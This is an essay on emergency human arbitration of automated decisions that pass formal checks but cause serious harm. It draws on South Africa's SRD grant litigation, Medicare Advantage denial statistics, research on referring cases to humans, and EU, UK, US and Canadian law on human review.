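# Emergency human arbitration of automated decisions that are formally correct but harmful

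## Correct decisions that do serious harm

Government agencies, insurers, banks and hospitals use automated decisions about people, which are decisions that software makes itself or that staff issue exactly as the software proposes. A formal check tests whether such a decision follows the rules and data that the system received. Correct but harmful decisions pass every formal check and still cause severe harm that the purpose of the rule does not require. One response is emergency arbitration, a fast procedure in which an arbitrator with binding authority may pause, change or cancel an automated decision. Arbitration does not have its commercial-law meaning here, and the arbitrator may be a judge, an official, a doctor or a panel.

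The problem can arise in South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 for working-age adults who cannot support themselves. The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, and about 8 million people receive it, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. Applicants whose income exceeds R624 a month do not qualify, and the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) tests this with an automated check of their bank accounts. Writing in Daily Maverick, Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa of the Centre for Applied Legal Studies describe a hypothetical unemployed person who collects money from relatives and friends for an aunt's funeral and applies for the grant after the burial. The check finds the deposits, and the system rejects the application without giving the applicant a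 chance to explain them. The centre represented an outside party that supported the challenge to the system. However, Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, also found that the check treats all deposits as income, whatever their purpose, and excludes anyone whose deposits for the month exceed R624.

Two civil-society organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, had gone to court in July 2023. Twala ruled for them in the High Court in Pretoria on 23 January 2025. He held that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money to which the person has a legal right. A funeral collection meets neither definition. He also declared invalid the regulations that authorised the bank check and the database checks, restricted applications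 to an online platform, and barred new evidence from appeals. In March 2025, Damons (2025) reported in *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* that Twala had given the government leave to appeal. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. On 25 November 2026, the parties were still waiting for it, Damons reported.

It is hard to say how many people the bank check has wrongly shut out. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect, and the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall in recipients to the digital application process. But Twala records that the same regulations cut the income threshold from R595 to R350, so the drop reflects both the software and a harsher rule.

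### Three kinds of failure

A harmful refusal can come from a misapplied rule, an unlawful rule, or a valid rule that the system applied correctly. It helps to distinguish these cases because their remedies differ.

A rule is misapplied when the decision departs from what the rule requires. Reuben Steiger, an entrepreneur, gives an example in *The Algorithm Said No*, published in The Contrarian. In December 2022 Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and, for her, Medicaid. They qualified, but the Texas eligibility system refused them. Anyone with the file, the rulebook and the authority to act could have corrected the decision by applying the rules.

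Software may correctly apply an unlawful rule, one that conflicts with higher law. South Africa's online-only application is an example. The platform turned away everyone without internet access because it followed a regulation that, according to Twala's ruling, breached the constitution. Correcting one applicant's file leaves the rule in place for the next applicant, so a court or lawmaker has to change the rule.

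Correct but harmful decisions are harder to find in court records, because a claimant who concedes that the rule was valid and correctly applied usually has no case. Suppose a court upholds the income threshold for a grant meant to relieve people who cannot feed themselves. A worker's regular wage is slightly above the threshold, and on payday someone robs her of all of it. She cannot feed herself this month, but every lawful reading of the rule excludes her.

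The funeral refusal is hard to classify as correct or incorrect. On Twala's reading, SASSA misapplied the word "income" and relied on an unlawful bank check to do so. The National Treasury reads the word to include gifts and loans, and argues that leaving them out would raise the cost of the grant by up to R60 billion a year. If the appeal court accepts the Treasury's reading and upholds the bank check, the same refusal would count as a valid rule correctly applied, although the applicant's hardship would be unchanged.

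The Treasury would presumably deny that such a refusal is needless harm. Its counsel, Gilbert Marcus, told the appeal court that no system handling millions of applications is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made", according to allAfrica's *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*. That is a fair defence of having a blunt rule, but a weaker one for enforcing it against a particular person once somebody knows that the money went to an undertaker.

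### Why a formal check misses the deciding fact

This example uses invented numbers for the funeral case. The specification, meaning the written instructions that the software carries out, is to add up the month's deposits and refuse if the total exceeds R624. Relatives have deposited R2,000, so the software refuses. An auditor who formally checks the refusal applies the same instructions to the same deposits and gets the same result, so the decision passes. If the software had refused someone with deposits of R200, the auditor's result would have differed, and the check would have exposed the mistake.

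Let *x* be the recorded data, *z* the facts about the person that nobody recorded, and *f* the specification. The software issues a decision *d*, and the formal check tests whether *d* = *f*(*x*), but whether *d* does severe harm depends on both *x* and *z*. An applicant who received R2,000 in wages and one who received R2,000 for a funeral have the same *x* and differ only in *z*. Any test built from *f* and *x* alone must therefore treat them identically, however often or carefully it is run. An unlawful rule also passes, because the check takes *f* as given and does not compare it with the constitution.

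The check can miss even a misapplied rule. If SASSA's programmers were told to count every deposit, their software followed its specification, and only someone who compared the specification with the regulation could find the misreading. The check also passes stale data, because it takes *x* as given too. Both sides in the High Court accepted that the government databases were unreliable. The applicants cited a research unit's 2021 estimate that using employment records one to two years out of date would wrongly reject about 35% of eligible people, and at the appeal they put the database error rate at 33%, according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. These are a litigant's figures for mistakes, and they do not estimate how often a correct decision does harm.

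In *Computerization, Discretion, Freedom*, Bratus and Shubina (2015) argue that a computer's representation of a situation is never complete, and that the exceptions a program fails to handle are as much a part of reality as the ordinary cases. In their view, automation can shift human discretion to a neighbouring task but cannot remove the need for it. In one of their examples, an automated drug dispenser in a hospital emergency department froze while a nurse was trying to get medicine for a critically ill patient. The dispenser had malfunctioned, but the backup, a sealed chest of drugs, was presumably stocked as specified. It was intended for patients already in cardiac arrest and did not contain the drugs this patient needed to prevent one. Staff found some of the drugs on top of another dispenser, and a runner fetched others from the pharmacy. Because the essay relies on individual cases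 like this one, it supports the claim that such exceptions occur but does not establish how often.

A better specification can prevent some of these harms. Twala's definition of income adds the question of whether the money arrives regularly, which would resolve the funeral applicant's case. When the same exception keeps recurring, redrafting the rule is surely better than arbitrating every case. But the new definition does not help the robbed worker. Each added question shrinks *z*, yet some cases remain that the drafters did not foresee or could not put into a form.

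Aristotle gave what is probably the oldest statement of this problem in the *Nicomachean Ethics* (Book V, chapter 10). Laws are general, he argues, and on some matters no general statement is right for every case. The lawmaker provides for the usual case, knowing that the provision will sometimes miss, and the fault lies in the subject matter rather than in the law or its author. Equity (*epieikeia*) corrects the law in such cases, with the judge deciding as the lawmaker would have decided with this case in view. In medieval England, people left without a remedy by the rigid procedures of the common-law courts petitioned the king, whose council passed the petitions to the Lord Chancellor. By the 14th century the Chancellor's office was working as a court of equity, the Court of Chancery. It later forbade litigants to enforce harsh common-law judgments, on pain of imprisonment. The 17th-century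 jurist John Selden objected that a chancellor's conscience was as uncertain a measure as a chancellor's foot. Chancery gradually responded by reporting its cases and following precedent, and its rules eventually became about as intricate as those of the common law.

### What separates emergency arbitration from other safeguards

Routine human approval requires a person to approve every decision before it takes effect. Herman van Eeden, counsel for SASSA, told the appeal court that the grant's system holds about 15 million people and that replacing automation with human intervention would bring "administrative paralysis", allAfrica reported. This is a strong objection to having officials review every decision, but a much weaker one to a procedure limited to cases where waiting would do serious damage.

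Van Eeden also acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, and answered that they could appeal. Under the regulations that Twala reviewed, an applicant had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal, but could not submit any evidence that SASSA did not have at the time of the application. The funeral applicant could therefore appeal but could not send in the undertaker's invoice. The government conceded in the High Court that this was too narrow. Twala struck out the ban and also found that the delay between application and appeal would be inordinate, a defect that allowing new evidence would not fix. Roberts reports the applicants' claim that 99% of appeals fail. A rate like that could result from a tribunal looking at the same data again, or from nearly all the refusals being right.

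Contact with a human is not enough either. SASSA told the appeal court that its free call centres provide human intervention in applications, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). But call-centre workers are arbitrators only if they can suspend or reverse the refusal. Austin phoned the Texas authorities repeatedly and never reached anyone who could explain the decision or take responsibility for it.

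An emergency stop, such as the stop button in EU law, works on the whole system. The South African applicants asked for something close to this as a fallback, an order that SASSA disregard the bank check for everyone until it had fixed the defects. Such an order suits a fault that affects every case, but it also suspends every correct refusal. A hold, which temporarily suspends one decision's effect while a human examines it, risks far less if it is wrong. SASSA would risk R370 a month by paying the funeral applicant provisionally.

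The person who notices the danger and the person with authority are often different people. Bratus and Shubina retell the story of Joe Bugajski, an asthma patient in intensive care in 2009. By his own account, he told staff nine times when he would need his next dose, and they typed it into his electronic record. When the dose did not arrive, a nurse looked for the prescription, could not find it, and ran to find a doctor who could authorise one. The cause was a record-keeping error, not a valid rule correctly applied. Still, the nurse could only raise the alarm, and by Bugajski's estimate there was about an hour for a doctor to act on it.

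That hour reflects the damage rate, the harm that accrues per unit of time until someone intervenes. An appeal that takes months may be tolerable when the loss is a sum of money that the agency can repay with interest. Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana, could not wait that long. Steiger writes in The Contrarian that the state's automated system cut off her benefits in 2009 because she had missed a recertification appointment while in hospital, and that she won her appeal the day after she died. His account is two sentences in an opinion piece published many years later, and it does not establish that losing her benefits shortened her life. He also does not say why she won, so it is unclear whether the system or its operators misapplied rules that excused people in hospital, or applied as written rules that made no exception. A hold would have kept her benefits running while somebody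 worked that out.

A procedure fast enough for a case like hers has several parts. A trigger, which is an event or signal, brings the case to the arbitrator. A hold suspends the decision's effect. The arbitrator then has to give a ruling on the merits, which is the final human decision on the case, by a deadline that fits the damage rate. An override replaces the automated decision with a human one and needs grounds, such as a hardship clause that lets an official depart from an unreasonably harsh result. Someone also has to follow up, or the software may issue the same refusal again next month.

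## How a harmful decision comes to a human's notice

An arbitrator can overrule only the decisions they know about. The affected person may complain, or a member of staff, a doctor or a lawyer may escalate the case. Software may also refer cases automatically because its output is uncertain or because the consequences could be severe.

### Complaints by the person affected

People who are refused often know facts that the database lacks. The funeral applicant, for example, knows what the deposits were for. A complaint could therefore expose a mistake, an unlawful rule or a valid rule that does needless harm, but few people complain.

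The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, the US public health insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Its insurers require prior authorisation (approval before treatment) for many expensive services. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, analyses the decisions that insurers report to the federal agency that runs Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

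These totals do not separate refusals that software proposed from those that staff worked out themselves, or mistakes from correctly applied rules. AI alone may not refuse a claim, and a clinician must oversee coverage decisions, according to WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026). KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a reversal rate of 67% for 2025. Its figures cover only standard, non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so the drop from 80.7% does not establish a trend. They also omit the share of refusals that people appealed.

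Many patients do not know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Others run out of energy or ideas. Amy Smith, a Kentucky teacher, had bile duct cancer. Her insurer paid for extensive tests to see whether she could have a liver transplant, then repeatedly refused to cover the transplant. "There's nothing else to do," her husband remembered thinking. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to help write appeal letters. The insurer did not answer questions about her case, so it is unclear whether it had misapplied its rules or applied them correctly and then relented.

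A complaint can also come too late. HealthDay's *She Struggled To Get A Lifesaving Drug* (2026) describes Margaret Hvatum, who has an immune deficiency and had relied on the same type of medicine for more than a decade. When she switched to Humana in January 2026, her old authorisation did not carry over and Humana refused to pay. She missed several weekly doses and was in hospital with an infection by the end of the month. If Humana's rules required a new authorisation and nobody had obtained one, the refusal may have been formally correct, which would make her case one of the closer real examples of a correct but harmful decision. The article does not establish whether a person or an automated system issued the refusal.

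### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

The 80.7% success rate covers only the refusals that people chose to appeal, presumably the ones they expected to win. Out of every 1,000 refusals in 2024, patients and doctors appealed 115 and won about 93. Nobody tested the other 885. Even if the insurers ruled correctly on every appeal, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all 885 were right, to 98%, if all 885 were wrong.

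A reversal does not prove that the refusal was a mistake, either. The original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied, as KFF points out. Insurers also have a strategic reason to reverse refusals. They must send every refusal they uphold on appeal to an independent reviewer, and a reversal there hurts the insurer's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals may prefer to grant those it gets.

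Reversal rates also depend heavily on the type of care. In June 2026, the HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, reported on nursing-facility requests at 19 large insurers in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. A companion report covered long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities. The last column of the table multiplies the two columns before it.

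| Type of care, 2024 | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals won | Refusals reversed, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital (June) | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Rehabilitation facility (June) | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility (June) | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| All services (full year) | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |

The share of appeals that patients won ranges from 36% to 95%, but the share of all refusals that were reversed ranges only from 9% to 17%. Much of the difference in success rates may therefore reflect who appeals. Rates also vary by insurer. For rehabilitation, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found reversal rates from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. The stage of the appeal also affects the rate. Independent reviewers,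 who see only the cases that insurers have not conceded, overturned just 3.0% of refusals in 2022, according to the Commonwealth Fund, a US health-research foundation.

Reading a random sample of refusals measures the error rate directly. The inspector general did this for the first week of June 2019. The Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* reports that investigators estimated that 1,631 of nearly 12,300 refusals, or 13%, were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. According to KFF, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals in 2019. The two sources cover different periods and sets of insurers, but the gap between 13% and 80% is far too wide for those differences to explain.

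The 13% includes two of the three kinds of failure. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that some insurers had used clinical criteria that Medicare's rules do not contain, which resembles the unlawful-rule problem. Others had demanded unnecessary documents or made manual and system errors, which are mistakes. The figure excludes correct but harmful refusals because the investigators compared each file with Medicare's rules. Any such refusals are in the remaining 87%, and nobody has counted them.

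### Escalation by staff, doctors and lawyers

A professional who deals with the person directly can see facts that are missing from the file, and can report the harm when the person is too ill or too intimidated to complain. US health insurance has a formal channel for this, an expedited track for requests where the standard wait could seriously jeopardise the patient's life, health or ability to regain maximum function. The test is whether delay could cause harm, so a doctor can meet it without claiming that anyone broke a rule.

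However, the expedited track mainly makes the decision faster. KFF found that in 2025 the large Medicare Advantage insurers refused 10% of expedited requests and 12% of standard ones. The two groups contain different patients and treatments, so the small gap does not show that insurers ignore urgency. But marking a case as urgent does not guarantee that the reviewer is allowed to depart from the rule.

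Lawyers are good at finding patterns across cases. Robert Austin, the father living in his car in El Paso, could not have known that his refusal was one of many. Texas RioGrande Legal Aid traced it to an eligibility system that had wrongly refused thousands of people, according to The Contrarian. A lawyer could prove these refusals were mistakes by pointing to the rules, but a lawyer for the robbed worker could not do the same unless the law contained a hardship clause. Lawyers are also scarce. Kevin De Liban, the legal-aid lawyer who defeated an Arkansas algorithm that cut disabled people's home care, now runs a nonprofit for such cases, but The Contrarian's writer doubts that one lawyer can keep pace with a national rollout.

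Front-line staff see far more cases, but their managers may not want to hear about them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that, between 2014 and 2019, sorted Polish jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override its classifications, but they had excessive workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. The paper does not estimate how many classifications were wrong.

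In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The government later conceded that its method of calculating the debts had no lawful basis. Because the fault lay largely in the method, an employee who checked only whether a notice followed it would have found nothing to escalate.

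Escalation also requires someone to be present to notice the problem. The South African grant takes applications only online, so no official meets the applicant. As an agency automates more of its front desk, fewer people remain who might notice that an applicant is in mourning or has no food.

### Automatic referral of uncertain cases

Automatic referral does not depend on anyone complaining. Its best-developed form is selective prediction, in which a system decides some cases and abstains from the rest. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) gives the standard definition. A predictor *h* produces a decision from the recorded data *x*, and a selection function *g* determines whether the system uses it:

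- if *g*(*x*) = 1, the system issues *h*(*x*);
- otherwise it abstains, and in the arrangement discussed here a human takes the case.

A system's coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. Usually *g* compares a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that *h*(*x*) is correct, with a threshold. At 95% coverage, humans receive the 5% of cases with the lowest scores.

This works only if low confidence scores go with errors. *System Switch* (2026) tested it on 600 questions from a game, with fast models handing their least confident answers to a slower reasoning model. For the model whose confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones, accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than when questions were handed over at random. There was no gain for two models whose confidence barely separated them. Every question had a right answer, so the result applies only to mistakes,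 not to decisions that are correct but harmful.

Learning to defer is a refinement that takes account of how well the human would do. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the computer scientist David Madras and colleagues with introducing it. Under the best possible rule, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sets it out, the system hands over a case when

*L*<sub>model</sub>(*x*) > *L*<sub>human</sub>(*x*) + *c*,

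where each *L* is the expected loss from letting that party decide and *c* is the cost of consulting the human. Suppose *c* is 2. If the model's expected loss is 10 and the human's is 9, the model keeps the case, because the human would hardly do better. If the losses are 4 and 1, the human gets it, although the model's expected loss is lower than before. An agency therefore needs to know how its reviewers perform as well as how its software performs. A referral rate alone is not enough to judge such a system, as *READY or Not* (2026) argues, because it leaves out what happens to the cases after referral.

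The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will refer unusual cases to a human, since many have no mechanism for doing so. Its paper recommends that a welfare system alert a human when income records conflict with declared income, or when there is undocumented hardship. Software can detect conflicting income figures by comparing them, but it cannot detect undocumented hardship unless the applicant has somewhere to report it.

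Confidence is a poor trigger for human review of decisions that are correct but harmful. A confidence score estimates the probability that a decision matches what the rule requires, given the recorded facts *x*. It takes no account of *z*, the facts that nobody recorded. SASSA's bank check is simple arithmetic, so it involves no uncertainty. If the agency replaced it with a statistical model trained on past results, confidence would be lowest for applicants with deposits near the R624 limit. It would be very high for the funeral applicant, because her R2,000 is so far above the limit that the rule clearly requires refusal. The model would refer an applicant with R630 to a human and refuse the funeral applicant automatically.

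The robbed worker earns only slightly more than the limit, so the model might happen to refer her case. But a reviewer asked only whether her wage exceeds R624 would confirm that it does and uphold the refusal. The reviewer also has to be asked whether the refusal would harm her.

Some evidence supports using confidence even when cases differ in importance. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gave each case its own misclassification cost and found that, on all five datasets, the cost-weighted error generally fell as the models abstained from more of their low-confidence cases. This is a good reason to use confidence to find high-cost mistakes, but it does not help with the funeral applicant, because the measure counts a correct classification as a success whatever happens to the person afterwards.

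### Automatic referral by severity

A severity trigger refers a case to a human because of what the decision would do to the person, even if the rule clearly requires that decision. An insurer might refer every refusal that would interrupt a life-sustaining drug, and a welfare agency every refusal that would leave a household with no recorded income. Because the trigger does not depend on the reason for the refusal, it can catch mistakes, decisions based on unlawful rules, and decisions that are correct but harmful.

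Designers can combine severity with probability. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) restates the classic rule for errors with unequal costs. Applied to referral, the rule is to send a case to a human when the probability of severe harm exceeds

*τ* = *C*<sub>review</sub> / (*C*<sub>miss</sub> + *C*<sub>review</sub>),

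where *C*<sub>review</sub> is the cost of a needless review and *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of leaving a harmful decision in place. If missing a harmful decision is 99 times as bad as a needless review, *τ* is 1%, and a human should see even a case that is 98% likely to be harmless. The paper also notes the weakness of fixed thresholds like this one: they need accurate probabilities, and fail when a model is overconfident.

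Language models do not apply such thresholds consistently. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) examines when models act on a prediction and when they escalate it, in five areas including loan approval. The implicit thresholds varied substantially between models, and neither size nor architecture predicted them. The models also misjudged their own accuracy. Prompting helped mainly with reasoning models, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju favour training models to reason explicitly about uncertainty and costs. Their data came from recorded human decisions, so a model that copied a loan officer's needlessly harsh refusal would presumably count as correct.

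Models inspect safety evidence more often when they can see that a potential harm is severe. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers varied the severity and probability of a harm and recorded whether a model inspected the evidence before acting. OpenAI's o3 did so in 15% of runs when the severity was negligible and in 89% when it was high. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 39% to nearly 100%. Changing the probability had much less effect. The response to severity is encouraging for catching grave cases, but a referral system that largely ignored probability would send its reviewers more cases than they could handle.

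When to hand a decision to a human depends on timing as well as severity. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats the handover as a stopping problem, in which waiting may produce better evidence but risks an action that nobody can undo. A handover helps most before the system commits to an action, and may help less as side effects accumulate. For an insurer, this means referring a refusal to a human before the patient misses a dose.

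Severity triggers still depend on what somebody has recorded. An insurer's file usually lists the drug, so software can look up what happens when a patient stops taking it. A grant refusal always costs the applicant the same R370 a month, but the file does not show which applicants have a relative who will feed them, so for cash benefits severity is often part of *z*.

### Rare harms and false alarms

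Even a good automatic trigger will mostly refer harmless cases if severe harm is rare. Suppose a hypothetical system makes 1,000,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are severely harmful. A trigger that flags 80% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 2% of the others would refer 800 harmful decisions and 19,980 harmless ones.

- Harmful decisions flagged: 80% of 1,000 = 800
- Harmless decisions flagged: 2% of 999,000 = 19,980
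- Total flagged: 20,780
- Precision, the share of flagged decisions that are harmful: 800 / 20,780 = about 3.85%

Reviewing the flagged decisions at 20 minutes each would take about 6,900 hours. Reviewers would see about 25 harmless cases for every harmful one, and 200 harmful decisions would never reach them.

The flag finds far more harmful decisions than random selection would. Reviewing 20,780 decisions at random would turn up only about 21. Whether finding one harmful decision justifies 25 needless reviews depends on the harm. Those reviews take a little over eight hours of staff time, which is little for a cancer patient's treatment but a lot for a parking fine. By the rule above, the average flagged case is worth reviewing whenever missing a harmful decision is more than about 25 times as bad as a needless review.

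False flags make up most of the workload, so reducing them raises precision more than catching more of the harmful decisions. Flagging all 1,000 harmful decisions would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false-flag rate to 1% would raise it to 7.4%.

An agency could also apply the flag only to refusals. Suppose the system refuses 7.7% of requests, as Medicare Advantage insurers did in 2024, and all 1,000 harmful decisions are among the 77,000 refusals. If the flag still wrongly marks 2% of the harmless refusals, it produces 1,520 false alarms, and precision rises to about 34%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because a flag for severe harm would mark few approvals even without this restriction. If all 19,980 false alarms were already refusals, the restriction would eliminate none of them.

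It is also hard to measure the equivalents of the 80% and 2% rates for a real flag. An agency's records of harmful decisions come largely from people who complained. A model trained on successful appeals would learn partly to recognise people who appeal, and testing it against the same records would not reveal the harmful decisions it missed among people who did not. Random sampling avoids this bias, but if one decision in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about ten harmful decisions. As the EDPS notes, sampling also happens after the decisions have taken effect, and it does not help people outside the sample.

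An agency can save reviewers' time by first asking the person for more information. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* distinguishes deferral from clarification, in which the system keeps the case and asks a question when the answer is likely to be useful enough to justify asking. SASSA could send a message asking what the deposits were for and whether the applicant has any other means of buying food. The answer would add part of *z* to the record, and the agency could reserve its reviewers for cases where the answer suggests serious harm. Some people will not reply, and they may include those in the most danger, as Omega Young's missed appointment shows. If someone does not reply, a human should review the case before the refusal takes effect.

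## Legal rights to a human decision

After someone notices a harmful refusal, a person with authority has to reconsider it. Several laws now give people a right to this reconsideration, or require organisations to involve a human even if nobody asks. Most of these laws regulate who makes the decision but don't change the rule being applied. A human reviewer can correct a mistake, but may be unable to help someone whom a valid rule correctly excludes.

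### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Examples include stopping a benefit or refusing a loan. The article applies however simple the software is, so it would cover a check that just adds up bank deposits, like South Africa's.

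An organisation may still let software decide alone if a contract makes that necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, Article 22 requires that law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. Welfare agencies generally act under a statute, so a benefit claimant's access to a human may depend on the safeguards in that statute. A loan applicant has a firmer guarantee of human intervention, although the claimant may have more to lose.

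The GDPR gives organisations one month to tell a person what they have done about a request for human intervention in an automated decision, and two more months if the request is complex. Article 22 does not suspend the decision while the person waits.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If the score had counted only as preparation for a decision taken by a person at the lender, Article 22 would have applied to neither company.

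The applicant also claimed that some of SCHUFA's data was wrong. The Court did not have to settle that, so the case leaves open whether the refusal was a mistake or followed from a correctly applied rule. Someone who relies on the ruling to exercise the right against a credit agency reaches an employee who can change the score, but only the lender can grant the loan.

The Court treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, provided that they inform the person affected and let that person make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as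 health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's Article 22, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision.

### When a human's involvement counts

Article 22 covers only decisions that software makes alone, so an organisation might try to escape it by adding a clerk who approves whatever the software proposes. The person affected could then be worse off than with no clerk, because they would get the same refusal but lose the right to contest it.

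The EU's data-protection authorities state in their guidelines on automated decision-making, revised in 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

To meet this test in the funeral applicant's case, the reviewer needs the authority to approve the grant despite the bank check, and enough competence to know what "income" means in the regulations. The relevant data must include the undertaker's invoice, which is not in the agency's file. The applicant must therefore be able to submit it, which is why the right to give one's point of view matters as much as the right to a human reviewer.

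A reviewer can fail the test while appearing to do the job. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes a large US health plan whose software may produce thousands of recommendations a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex cases, look over the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a time. Knight's article, written for a software vendor, describes a typical workflow rather than a documented case. Still, a clerk who had to approve 300 refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day would have 90 seconds for each, hardly enough to read a medical file.

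Reviewers may also lack formal authority. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Most complaints concerned the method rather than faulty arithmetic, so a reviewer who could only correct calculations would not have helped either.

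In other cases reviewers have the authority but seldom use it. Police in Durham, England, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects by risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool, according to the EDPS, which does not report how often the tool's predictions were wrong. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS suggests that organisations treat the decisions as automated by default, as a matter of good practice rather than an interpretation of the law.

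California's privacy regulations use a similar test to define the technology they cover. The technology must "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, as CCIA (2026), a technology-industry association, points out. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Where the regulations apply, consumers can opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. A company need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but companies already using such technology have until January 2027 to comply. They do not bind government agencies, so they would not help anyone refused a public benefit.

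Colorado's new law, by contrast, applies whenever the software's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, even if a human also took part. The association objects that this threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine business. The law will cover decisions that people considered carefully, but it also removes the incentive to add a nominal reviewer, because doing so no longer exempts the decision.

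### Duties that apply without a request

Some laws require human involvement without giving the affected person a right to demand it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefits office could satisfy both articles without its overseer looking at a particular claimant's case.

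Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles people to an explanation of serious adverse decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, which may help them appeal under another law. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act and still endanger people, but it gives powers to market regulators rather than to the person affected.

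These provisions will have little effect for some time. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) identifies Regulation 2026/1744 as the measure that revised the schedule for several high-risk duties. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so it may be hard to use before those dates. The Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a simple deposit check would probably fall outside it, even if it refused more people than a complex model.

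Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, where the effects are likely to be brief or reversible, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels, where they are likely to be lasting or irreversible. This resembles the severity trigger described earlier, except that it rates the system rather than each person's situation. If a department rates the system for a small grant as low-impact, the software can refuse an applicant who will go hungry without the money.

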